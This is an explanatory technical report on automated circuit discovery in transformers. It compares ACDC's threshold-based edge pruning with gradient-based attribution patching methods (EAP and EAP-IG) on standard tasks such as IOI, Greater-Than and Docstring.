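# Graded importance scores and in-or-out membership in automated circuit discovery

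## Circuits, patching and the two ways to record importance

Automated circuit discovery is a set of methods for finding the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a model's internal computations as well as its outputs. Most work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Even a small transformer has tens of thousands of internal connections, but researchers expect only a small share of them to matter much for a narrow task, such as working out which of two people received a gift.

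A discovery method can report its result as a circuit, a subset of the network in which every connection is either in or out, or as a list of importance scores, one real number per connection. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that produces circuits by removing connections one at a time. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate importance scores for every connection at once. Both methods represent the network in the same way and depend on the same basic experiment.

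### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes text as input, split into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns every possible next token a number called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The model computes the logits through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most often, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

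Heads and MLPs do not overwrite one another's results. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later components read that total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1…ℓ} (Attn_k + MLP_k)

where h_0 is the numerical encoding of the input tokens and Attn_k is itself the sum of the outputs of the heads in layer k. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before each component reads the stream. For a fixed input this step amounts to little more than multiplying by a single number, so the additive picture holds to a good approximation.

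This sum lets researchers treat the model as a graph. Each head and each MLP is a node, with the input encoding at one end and the logits at the other, and an edge runs from every node to every later node that reads its output. A node's input is the sum of the outputs of all the nodes with an edge into it, so a researcher can replace the term from one edge and leave the others unchanged. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used this to change what MLP 10 of GPT-2 small sends directly to the logits, while MLP 11 still received MLP 10's normal output. Replacing MLP 10's whole output would have changed the input to both.

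### Activation patching

The basic experiment uses a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a similar, corrupted prompt that does not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the stored value. If the model now favours "Rome" less, the activation carried information about the landmark that the answer depends on. Repeating the swap for every node, or every edge, shows which ones matter for the behaviour.

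Clean activations can also be inserted into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not equivalent, because corrupting an activation in a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In this report, activation patching means inserting corrupted activations into a clean run, as ACDC does.

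Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that detects that the answer should be a country, since that component does the same thing on both prompts.

The simplest alternative to a replacement activation from a corrupted prompt is zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried this for *Interpretability in the Wild* and got noisy results, perhaps because later nodes rely on an earlier node's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing removes. They instead replaced each activation with its mean over a set of related sentences. This erases information that varies across those sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what is constant,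 such as the fact that it is passing on a name.

Conmy and colleagues prefer corrupted values, arguing that zeros and means both push the model into states it would never reach on real text. Their experiments only partly support this. On Docstring, one of the tasks described below, using zeros instead of corrupted values at the same cutoff gave a circuit of 177 edges rather than 98, and the larger circuit matched the full model much less closely. On a task that involves continuing a repeated sequence, zeros generally gave the better match. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also patch with corrupted values but expect that patching with means would give similar results.

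Corrupting prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings is riskier than swapping in similar words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods and found that they picked out different sets of attention heads on the same task. Under noise, one early head appeared to harm performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had disrupted the head itself.

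### Measuring the change in output

Patching also requires a measure of how far the output moved, usually the logit difference or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Changes that raise or lower both logits equally don't affect it, so it isolates the choice between the two answers. It is also a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so a component's contribution adds roughly the same amount to it whatever the starting point. By contrast, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, increasing a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. However, a patch that only damages the model may increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, and so look like an improvement.

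The KL divergence compares the whole output distribution. If P(t) is the full model's probability for next token t and Q(t) the patched model's, then

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Computing it doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, but it also reflects changes unrelated to the task.

Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it partly because it can reveal negative components, parts of the model that work against the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues found the KL divergence the least flawed of the measures they tried. Much of the disagreement comes from using the measures for different purposes. A rise in the logit difference is informative when a person patches one head. But an algorithm that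 searches for the highest logit difference will discard every negative component it tests, and can end up with a subgraph that scores higher on the task than the model it is supposed to describe. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, some subgraphs reached logit differences above 15 on a task where the full model scores about 4.

### Three standard tasks and their known circuits

Researchers usually test discovery methods on behaviours for which someone has already worked out a circuit by hand, and they use that circuit as the answer key. Three such tasks recur in the literature.

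In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A standard corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and no answer stands out. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names in GPT-2 small, which gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Two further heads are negative components, which lower the correct name's logit.

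Greater-Than uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The corrupted prompt changes the start year's last two digits to 01. A single logit difference makes little sense with so many correct answers, so Hanna and colleagues measured the total probability of years after the start year minus the total probability of the other years. In their circuit, attention heads pass the start year to MLPs in the last four layers, which raise the probability of later years.

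The Docstring task uses a smaller model with four layers and no MLPs. The prompt is a Python function with arguments including state, size and shape, in that order, followed by a documentation string that already describes state and size. At the next ":param" the model should write "shape". The corrupted version randomises the variable names in both the arguments and the documentation string.

To use these circuits as answer keys, Conmy and colleagues had to write each one out edge by edge:

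| Task | Model | Edges in the full graph | Edges in the known circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 32,923 | 1,041 | 3.2% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 32,923 | 262 | 0.8% |
| Docstring | 4-layer, attention only | 1,377 | 37 | 2.7% |

These counts depend heavily on how one draws the graph. An attention head has three inputs: a query and a key, which together decide which positions the head attends to, and a value, which determines what it copies from them. Hanna and colleagues (2024) count the edges into each input separately, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges. Conmy and colleagues' total is 432 higher, or three more for each of the model's 144 heads, presumably because their graph also counts a link inside the head for each input. If the graph gave each head a single input, it would have only 11,611 edges.

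Splitting nodes by token position also changes the graph. In the Docstring model, one head does different jobs at two positions, and a graph with a single node for that head cannot separate them. Researchers must also decide which edges to count as part of a known circuit. Taking the Docstring circuit as a set of eight heads with all their connections gives 464 edges, against 37 for the specific connections that its discoverers thought most important. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, and added the MLPs, which the original study had not analysed. An edge count such as 1,041 therefore depends partly on the conventions used to define the circuit, as well as on GPT-2 itself.

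### A label or a score for each edge

A circuit amounts to a label i_e for every edge e, equal to 1 if the edge is in and 0 if it is out. Hanna and colleagues turn the labels into a model that anyone can run. Let z_u be the output of node u in the current run and z'_u its output on the corrupted prompt. The input to a node v is then

Σ_{e=(u,v)} [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z'_u ]

with the sum taken over all edges into v. Suppose v reads from nodes a, b and c, and the circuit keeps only the edges from a and c. Its input becomes z_a + z'_b + z_c. If every label is 1, the model behaves exactly as it does on the clean prompt, and if every label is 0, exactly as on the corrupted one. In between, z_u is not simply the clean value, because node u may itself have received some corrupted inputs. Corruption anywhere upstream carries through the circuit, as it should if the test is to involve the circuit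 as a whole.

That test measures faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone, with all other edges patched, reproduces the full model's behaviour. The test is demanding because most of the network receives inputs that point to the wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues ran their Greater-Than circuit this way and recovered 89.5% of the model's probability difference. When they instead corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model clean, the probability difference fell from 81.7% to −36.6%, so the model now gave impossible years more probability than possible ones. Wang and colleagues, who replaced whole nodes with mean values, recovered 87% of the logit difference on IOI.

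An edge score records something else. In its basic form, following Barez and colleagues, it is the change in the output measure M when a single edge is patched:

s_e = M(clean run) − M(clean run with only e patched)

The score compares the full model with the model in which one edge's label i_e is 0 and all the other labels are 1. Averaging over many prompts gives one number per edge for the task. When M is the logit difference, a large positive score means that patching the edge alone weakens the behaviour, a score near zero means that it has little effect, and a negative score means that it strengthens the behaviour.

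Graded scores preserve differences in importance that in-or-out labels discard. Wang and colleagues found that the heads in their IOI circuit vary widely in importance, and that some account for only about 1% of the logit difference in the tests designed to show their effect. In the circuit, these heads have the same status as the ones that write the answer. But a score of 0.03 is not a setting of i_e, so researchers must choose which edges to keep before they can run the result as a model or measure its faithfulness.

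Ranking the edges lets a researcher choose the circuit's size afterward. They can keep the top 100 edges for a diagram small enough to read, or the top 1,000 from the same list for a closer match to the model. With ACDC, getting a circuit of a different size requires setting a new threshold and searching the graph again.

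## How ACDC decides whether an edge stays or goes

To build a circuit, ACDC starts with every edge in place and tries removing them one at a time. Removing an edge means patching it so that it carries its value from the corrupted prompt. If the output barely changes, ACDC makes the removal permanent. The user supplies the graph, the pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ that sets how much change is too much.

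### The search, edge by edge

Let G be the full model and H the subgraph that remains at a given point in the search. ACDC runs H with all the other edges patched. Conmy and colleagues measure how far H has drifted from the model by D_KL(G‖H), the KL divergence between the two outputs, averaged over all the prompts. They run the model on the corrupted prompts once at the start and store the activations, so each later test takes one forward pass per clean prompt. The search then goes as follows:

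1. Set H equal to G, so that D_KL(G‖H) = 0.
2. Sort the nodes from output to input, so that each node comes after all the nodes that read from it.
3. Take the next node v and an edge w → v into it. Remove this edge from H to get H_new, and run H_new.
4. If D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ, replace H with H_new. Otherwise, keep H as it is.
5. Do the same for the other edges into v, then move on to the next node. After the last node, return H.

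In GPT-2 small, the search begins at the logits, which have 157 incoming edges: one from the input encoding, 12 from the MLPs and 144 from the attention heads. ACDC tests all of these, then the edges into the last MLP, then those into the heads of the last layer, and so on back to the input.

Working backward has a practical advantage because ACDC has already decided on every edge leaving a node when it reaches that node. If it removed them all, the node no longer affects any other node, so patching its inputs gives a difference of exactly zero in step 4. ACDC then removes those inputs too, for any positive τ.

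In the opposite case, ACDC keeps the edge w → v and later removes every edge into w. Node w then produces its corrupted output, so w → v carries the corrupted value whether or not it belongs to the circuit. Deleting such leftover edges doesn't change what the circuit computes, and Conmy and colleagues deleted them from their diagram of the IOI circuit.

The same procedure works with any measure F that should stay low, removing an edge when F(H_new) − F(H) < τ. The appendix of the ACDC paper has the two terms swapped. As printed, the formula would discard every edge whose removal raises F.

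### A graded effect reduced to a yes or no

Like an edge score, the quantity ACDC compares with τ is a real number. For the first edge tested, both come from the same experiment, because H is still the full model. Once ACDC has removed an edge, it measures the effect of patching each later edge in what remains of the model, rather than in an otherwise intact model as an edge score does.

ACDC then uses this number only to decide whether to keep the edge. At τ = 0.05, it removes an edge whether the rise is 0.0001 or 0.049, and keeps it whether the rise is 0.051 or 3. If removing an edge brings H closer to the full model, the difference is negative and ACDC removes the edge at any threshold. A researcher could save these numbers, but they would rank the edges poorly because each one measures an edge's effect in a different subgraph.

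The threshold also limits only how much each removal can increase D_KL(G‖H). The divergence starts at zero, so its final value is the sum of the changes from all accepted removals, which is guaranteed only to stay below τ times the number of edges removed. On Docstring, a run at τ = 0.005 ended with a divergence of 0.33, or 66 times the threshold.

The gap between a circuit's total divergence and the threshold τ is wider in larger graphs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models, which are openly available language models, using a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Their thresholds ranged from about 0.00025 to 0.0016, and the circuits they used to choose those thresholds had divergences of 0.24 to 0.50, roughly 150 to 1,150 times τ. These results make sense only if τ limits the increase in divergence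 at each step, as in Conmy and colleagues' algorithm. The paper writes the pruning condition as a limit on total divergence, but a search that enforced such a limit could hardly have ended so far above it.

### Two edges that back each other up

The difference between ACDC's conditional test and a fixed set of scores matters most when edges can substitute for one another. Suppose that edges a and b both carry the information the model needs, so either one alone is mostly sufficient, and that ACDC visits a first. Removing only a raises the KL divergence by 0.10, removing only b raises it by 0.02, and removing both raises it by 1.00.

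With a threshold of τ = 0.05, ACDC keeps edge a because removing it would worsen the metric by 0.10. The graph is therefore still complete when ACDC tests edge b. Removing b worsens the metric by only 0.02, so ACDC removes it, leaving only a in the circuit.

At τ = 0.20, removing edge a raises the divergence by only 0.10, which is below the threshold, so ACDC removes it. Without a as a backup, removing edge b would raise the divergence by 0.90, from 0.10 to 1.00, so ACDC keeps b, and the final circuit contains only that edge.

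Raising the threshold has therefore replaced one edge with the other and left the circuit the same size. Circuits found at two thresholds need not be nested, and τ is not a cutoff on a fixed ranking of edges. A cutoff on any ranking that puts a above b can keep both edges, a alone or neither, but never b alone.

Cutting the independent scores at 0.20 gives a third result. Both 0.10 and 0.02 fall below the cutoff, so both edges go, and the full 1.00 is lost. The table adds what ACDC would do if it visited b first:

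| Threshold | ACDC, a first | ACDC, b first | Cutting the independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | keeps a (divergence 0.02) | keeps a (0.02) | keeps a (0.02) |
| 0.20 | keeps b (0.10) | keeps a (0.02) | keeps neither (1.00) |

ACDC avoids the worst outcome because it measures b again after removing a, but it doesn't necessarily find the best circuit. At τ = 0.20, it keeps b with a divergence of 0.10, although keeping a instead would have given 0.02 with the same number of edges.

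In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) define the interaction between two edges as the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate effects. In the example this is 1.00 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.88. If the interaction were zero, patching b would have an effect of 0.02 whether or not a was present, and the order of the two tests would not matter.

Real models contain interactions at least this strong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identifies three edges in GPT-2 small that run from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. With the rest of the model intact, removing any one of them left accuracy on IOI at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. If each edge were scored separately by its effect on accuracy, all three would score near zero.

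### How much the visiting order matters

Sorting the nodes from output to input doesn't determine the order of heads within a layer, because they work in parallel. Conmy and colleagues let the user choose the order of the edges into a node. By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. On a task that involves continuing a repeated sequence, the researchers got better results by taking the heads in ascending order. The numbers are only labels, so renumbering the heads in a layer wouldn't change the model's behaviour but could change the circuit that ACDC returns.

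Chen and colleagues measured how large this effect is on IOI. They ran ACDC repeatedly at one threshold, changing only the order of the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, while 608 appeared in at least one. On average, the circuits still gave the correct name the higher probability on about 91% of prompts, so the variation isn't simply due to failed searches. When they patched with zeros instead of corrupted values, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges. In those runs, 302 edges appeared every time, and 6,951, about a fifth of the graph, appeared at least once.

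Small changes in the prompts can change the same decisions. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using sets of tokens that varied in how common they were in the training data, and repeated each extraction three times with new prompts. The circuits differed in structure even between repeats with equally common tokens. Yet edges that looked specific to one set of tokens also helped on the others, and in the four larger models a core shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their explanation is that many edges can be removed one at a time but not all together, so a greedy search has to keep some of them, and slight differences in the data determine which.

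An edge's absence from an ACDC circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the edge may have had a backup that ACDC hadn't tested yet. If ACDC keeps an edge, that is better evidence, but only that the edge mattered to the subgraph that remained when ACDC tested it.

ACDC also tests each edge only once, so an edge that mattered when it was tested stays in even if later removals make it redundant. A greedy algorithm in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) repeatedly goes through the remaining components until it can't remove any single one without failing a faithfulness test. This removes redundant components, but the result still depends on the order of removal.

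*LAWFUL* (2026) addresses both the ordering problem and the lack of nesting. Its method selects components rather than edges, and its thresholds are target shares of the model's original score, from 0.3 to 0.9. For each target, it adds components until the circuit reaches that share, then tries deleting components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest resulting circuit. It deletes only components that it added for the current target, so every circuit contains the one before it. Eight orders are a tiny sample of the possible ones, so the final circuit may not be the smallest that would work.

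### KL divergence or logit difference

The choice of measure also affects which edges survive. To use the logit difference, Conmy and colleagues reverse its sign, so that a lower value means better performance. ACDC then removes an edge if doing so lowers the original logit difference by less than τ. Removing a negative component raises the logit difference, so ACDC discards these components at every threshold. On IOI, the runs with the logit difference never recovered the two negative heads.

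KL divergence increases with any departure from the full model's output, even one that improves task performance. Removing a negative head therefore increases it, and ACDC will keep the head if the threshold is low enough. In practice the threshold had to be very low, and the resulting circuit also contained many heads that are not in the known circuit.

A natural alternative is to reward a subgraph for matching the full model's logit difference instead of exceeding it. The condition becomes

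|F(H_new) − F(G)| − |F(H) − F(G)| < τ

For KL divergence this is identical to the ordinary condition, since D_KL(G‖G) is zero and the divergence is never negative. For the logit difference it creates a new problem, because the decision then depends even more on what ACDC removed earlier. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference of H moved between 1.5 and 5.0, on both sides of the full model's value of about 4.1. Removing a helpful edge brings H closer to the full model when H is above that value, so the edge goes, but makes the match worse when H is below it, so the edge may stay.

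Conmy and colleagues also tried removing an edge only if the logit difference changed by less than τ in either direction. This protects negative components, but it recovered the IOI circuit less well than maximising the logit difference, and much less well than using KL divergence. Results like these led them to prefer KL divergence, although they warn that performance varied too much between tasks to support a general rule.

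KL divergence also has a drawback, because it covers the model's predictions for every possible next token, including those unrelated to the task. Chen and colleagues' experiments with Edge Pruning, which finds a circuit by optimising all the edge labels together, suggest that this makes circuits larger. On IOI, circuits trained to match the full output distribution had 499 edges on average, against 320 for circuits trained only to favour the correct name. The circuits trained on the full distribution were also more alike from run to run. Their least similar pair shared 34% of its combined edges, compared with 6% for the task-only circuits. Chen and colleagues think the extra edges preserve parts of the output that have little to do with the task. If ACDC behaves the same way, some of the edges it keeps under KL divergence serve the model's general predictions rather than the behaviour under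 study.

### The cost of testing every edge

No search could try every possible circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) states that scoring every subset of M components takes 2^M forward passes, which is about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone. ACDC needs at most one evaluation per edge, or 32,923 for the full graph of GPT-2 small. Each evaluation covers all the prompts, so with the 50 prompts that Conmy and colleagues used for IOI, a complete search takes about 1.6 million forward passes.

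A more careful greedy search would, at each step, remove the edge whose removal does the least harm. In the two-edge example, it would remove b first and keep a, the better of the two single-edge circuits. But it would have to remeasure every remaining edge after each removal, which could take more than 500 million evaluations on the same graph.

ACDC's tests also have to run in sequence. ACDC can process many prompts at once, but it can't test the next edge until it has decided whether to keep the last one, because H depends on that decision. Tan and colleagues therefore write both the total work and the longest chain of dependent steps as sums over all the edges tested. Separate patches to the full model don't depend on each other, so with enough hardware they could all run at the same time.

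Conmy and colleagues ran one search in 8 minutes on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU, using a simplified IOI graph that didn't split each head into query, key and value. Some of the larger searches, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, took several hours. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) introduced AutoCircuit, a library that ran ACDC much faster than the original code on a small two-layer model. Its speed did not depend on how many edges the circuit kept.

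Repeating the search at several thresholds multiplies the compute required. Bayat Makou and colleagues used AutoCircuit to try 11 thresholds for each of their five models before extracting the final circuits. The whole process took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited how many thresholds and repeat runs they could try.

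## How attribution patching gives every edge a score

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects that a search like ACDC measures with thousands of separate tests. A gradient describes how fast the output changes as an internal value changes, and standard machine-learning software can compute the gradients throughout a network at once. Multiplying the gradient at an edge by the change patching would make there estimates the effect of the patch without running it.

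In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda described the technique as a fast way to find components worth testing properly. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to every edge in the graph and built circuits from the highest-scoring edges, a method they called edge attribution patching (EAP).

### From a patch to a gradient

Take an edge e from node u to node v. Patching it changes one term in v's input, from the clean output z_u to the corrupted output z'_u. Let M be the output measure, such as the logit difference, and let ∇_v M be its gradient with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats M as a straight line near the clean run, gives

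M(clean run with only e patched) ≈ M(clean run) + (z'_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

The last term is the EAP score:

Δ_e = (z'_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

Attribution patching predicts how much M would change if one edge were patched and the rest of the model were left intact. The edge score s_e defined earlier describes the same experiment but has the opposite sign, because it subtracts the patched result from the clean one. The prediction would be exact if M were a linear function of the value on the edge.

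Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and the gradient at v were (2, −1). Node a outputs (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, a change of (−1, 1). Its edge into v scores −2 − 1 = −3, so patching it should lower M by 3. Node b gives the same output on both prompts, so its edge scores 0 however much v depends on it. Node c's output changes by (1, 2), more than node a's, but its edge also scores 0 because a change in that direction doesn't affect M.

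In a real model, each node has an output at every token position. EAP adds up the products over positions, then averages the totals over many pairs of prompts.

### Why three passes are enough

The formula seems to require a separate gradient for every edge. But v's input is a sum, so a small change to it has the same effect on M whichever edge delivers it. All the edges into v therefore share one gradient. Node u also sends the same output to every later node, so its edges all share one difference z'_u − z_u. The calculation takes four steps:

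1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the outputs again and compute M.
3. Run one backward pass from M and store the gradient at every node's input.
4. For each edge, multiply the sender's difference by the receiver's gradient.

GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that send output and 445 inputs that receive it, counting three for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the logits. Attribution patching can score all 32,491 edges using one activation difference per sending node and one gradient per input.

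Measuring the same effects directly would take 32,491 forward passes for each prompt. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so EAP takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, roughly 8,000 times fewer. For GPT-2 XL, a larger model, he estimates a 30,000-fold reduction in compute when scoring every head at each position of a 100-token prompt.

Nanda's version inserts clean activations into a corrupted run and takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. It therefore predicts how much each activation would restore the behaviour, whereas EAP predicts how much corrupting each edge would damage it.

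An older pruning method computes almost the same quantity for nodes. In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig introduced the head importance score for pruning (HISP), which ranks attention heads to decide which ones to delete. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to use corrupted activations instead of zeros, and to cover MLPs and the separate inputs of each head. Their score for a node u is

I_u = average over prompts of |(z_u − z'_u) · ∂M/∂z_u|

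Apart from the absolute value, this is attribution patching applied to a node. The gradient is now taken at the node's output, so it covers every path from u to the logits. Since u's output is added to the input of each later node, the signed score of a node is the sum of the EAP scores of its outgoing edges. A head with one strongly positive edge and one strongly negative edge can therefore have a node score near zero. HISP takes the absolute value on each prompt before averaging, so opposite effects on different prompts don't cancel, but the effects of a node's edges can still cancel within a prompt.

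### What the sign means

When M is the logit difference, an edge that supports the behaviour has a negative EAP score, because patching it should lower M. Syed and colleagues checked this on IOI by grouping edges according to the role of the head they start from. Edges from name movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output, had mostly negative scores, while edges from the circuit's two negative name movers had mostly positive scores. Scores for edges from earlier heads, such as those that detect the repeated name, were centred on zero.

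Sign conventions vary between papers. Hanna and colleagues use a loss equal to −M in the same formula, so an edge that supports the behaviour scores above zero. Subtracting the corrupted output from the clean one has the same effect. Comparing published scores requires checking each paper's convention, because ranking edges from highest to lowest can otherwise put the most harmful ones first.

Syed and colleagues rank edges by absolute value, |Δ_e|, so a name mover and an equally strong negative name mover rank equally. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Hanna and colleagues also select by absolute score, to keep negative components in the circuit. The absolute value shows whether an edge matters, but the sign is needed to show whether it helps or hurts.

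### How close the estimates come

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with measured patching effects on Docstring, where the model is small enough to patch every edge. The match was weak, with a straight line through the points accounting for 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). The line's slope was 0.531, and they concluded that EAP overstates the importance of edges by about a factor of two.

The low slope of 0.531 mostly reflects how poorly the estimated and measured effects agreed edge by edge, so halving every EAP score would not fix the ranking. For an ordinary best-fit line, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two sets' spreads. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531 / 0.52, or about 1.02, which means the estimated and measured effects were spread about equally widely.

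However, EAP clearly overestimated the effects of some edges. To see why, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the value on an edge from clean to corrupted and recorded the logit difference along the way. For one outlier, patching slightly improved performance, but EAP predicted a much larger improvement. The curve started steeply and then flattened, while EAP extended the initial slope all the way to the corrupted value. The other outliers they examined followed the same pattern, and all of them were edges from the model's embeddings. The researchers suspect that the intermediate values, which are weighted averages of two embeddings, are unlike the inputs the model normally receives.

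Later measurements show that the error depends heavily on the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested attribution patching on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they averaged the error over the five heads with the largest measured effects and divided it by the full range of effects. This error was 7% on Greater-Than in Gemma-2-2B and 69% on factual statements in the smaller Pythia-410M. In GPT-2, it was 18% on IOI and 44% on Greater-Than.

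Errors of this size can change which components are included in a circuit. For one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names, attribution patching underestimated the effect on IOI by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, so keeping the top 20 heads by attribution score would leave it out.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the next term in the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change made by the patch and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, then

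true effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The middle term measures how the slope changes along the patch. It depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds, and it has almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the patched component itself. Adding this term reduced the error on IOI in GPT-2 from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error on IOI from 22% to 47% because the patch was too large for the expansion to work, but using five steps reduced it to 18%.

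Each component needs its own correction, which gives up much of the speed of attribution patching. Zhang and Wang therefore correct only the components where the second term is large relative to the first. On IOI in GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

Errors don't necessarily average out over more prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next, and that many components' errors on a single prompt share the same sign. They therefore measured a small sample of components exactly on each prompt and added the sample's median error to the remaining estimates to correct them. For individual MLP neurons in a 9-billion-parameter model, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same computing time measuring only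 the neurons with the largest estimates.

Corrections learned from earlier prompts worked even better for average effects over a dataset, cutting the error on factual completion by 75% to 79%. These improvements are in the estimated effects of separate patches, and Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate individual effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

### Flat gradients and EAP-IG

EAP can also miss an effect entirely if the output is flat near the clean value. Suppose the output is min(1, 2a), with a = 1 on the clean prompt and a = 0 on the corrupted one. Patching changes the output from 1 to 0. But the output is constant for every a above 0.5, so the gradient at the clean value is 0, and the EAP score, the change in a times the gradient, is −1 × 0 = 0.

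EAP gives every edge a score of zero when the measure is KL divergence. Before any patching, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, and the gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures such as the logit difference. ACDC can use KL divergence because it tests the effect of removing each edge instead of relying on a gradient.

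To get around flat gradients, Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, an older method for judging which parts of an input matter. It averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts. Let x and x' be the clean and corrupted token embeddings, and let m be the number of steps. In terms of M, the score is

Δ_e = (z'_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1…m} ∇_v M(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))

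In the example, five steps put a at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradients are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.8. Multiplying this average by the change in a, which is −1, gives a score of −0.8, much closer to the true −1. With one step, the formula uses the gradient at the clean prompt and reduces to EAP.

The same averaging makes KL divergence usable. If the divergence were (1 − a)², patching would raise it from 0 to 1. EAP would still predict no change, while five-step EAP-IG would predict a rise of 0.8.

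Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which made EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. They tried up to 50 steps on three tasks, and any number above two gave about equally faithful circuits. Averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, with no blends between them, did about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks. The exception was subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose between forms such as "is" and "are".

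EAP-IG is less exact than the min(1, 2a) example suggests. In that example, blending the prompts changes only a. In a real model, blending them changes every activation, whereas patching one edge changes only what that edge carries. Adding steps therefore doesn't guarantee that the score will approach the measured effect. Integrating separately along each component's own patch would match the experiment, but Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model.

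This helps explain why Hanna and colleagues found mixed results when they compared both methods with measured patching effects. EAP-IG's scores correlated with the measured effects at above 0.8 on all six tasks, and always more strongly than EAP's did. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges matched the measured ranking less well than EAP's did.

These findings are compatible because the two comparisons weight edges differently. An ordinary correlation depends mostly on the few edges with large effects, while the rank correlation that Hanna and colleagues used counts every pair of edges equally, so it depends mostly on the order of thousands of edges that hardly matter. EAP-IG generally agreed with the measured ranking better than EAP only among the top 50 or so edges. On subject–verb agreement, it gave a high score to an edge that the task depends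 on and that EAP had missed, the one from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

### Adding up scores across positions

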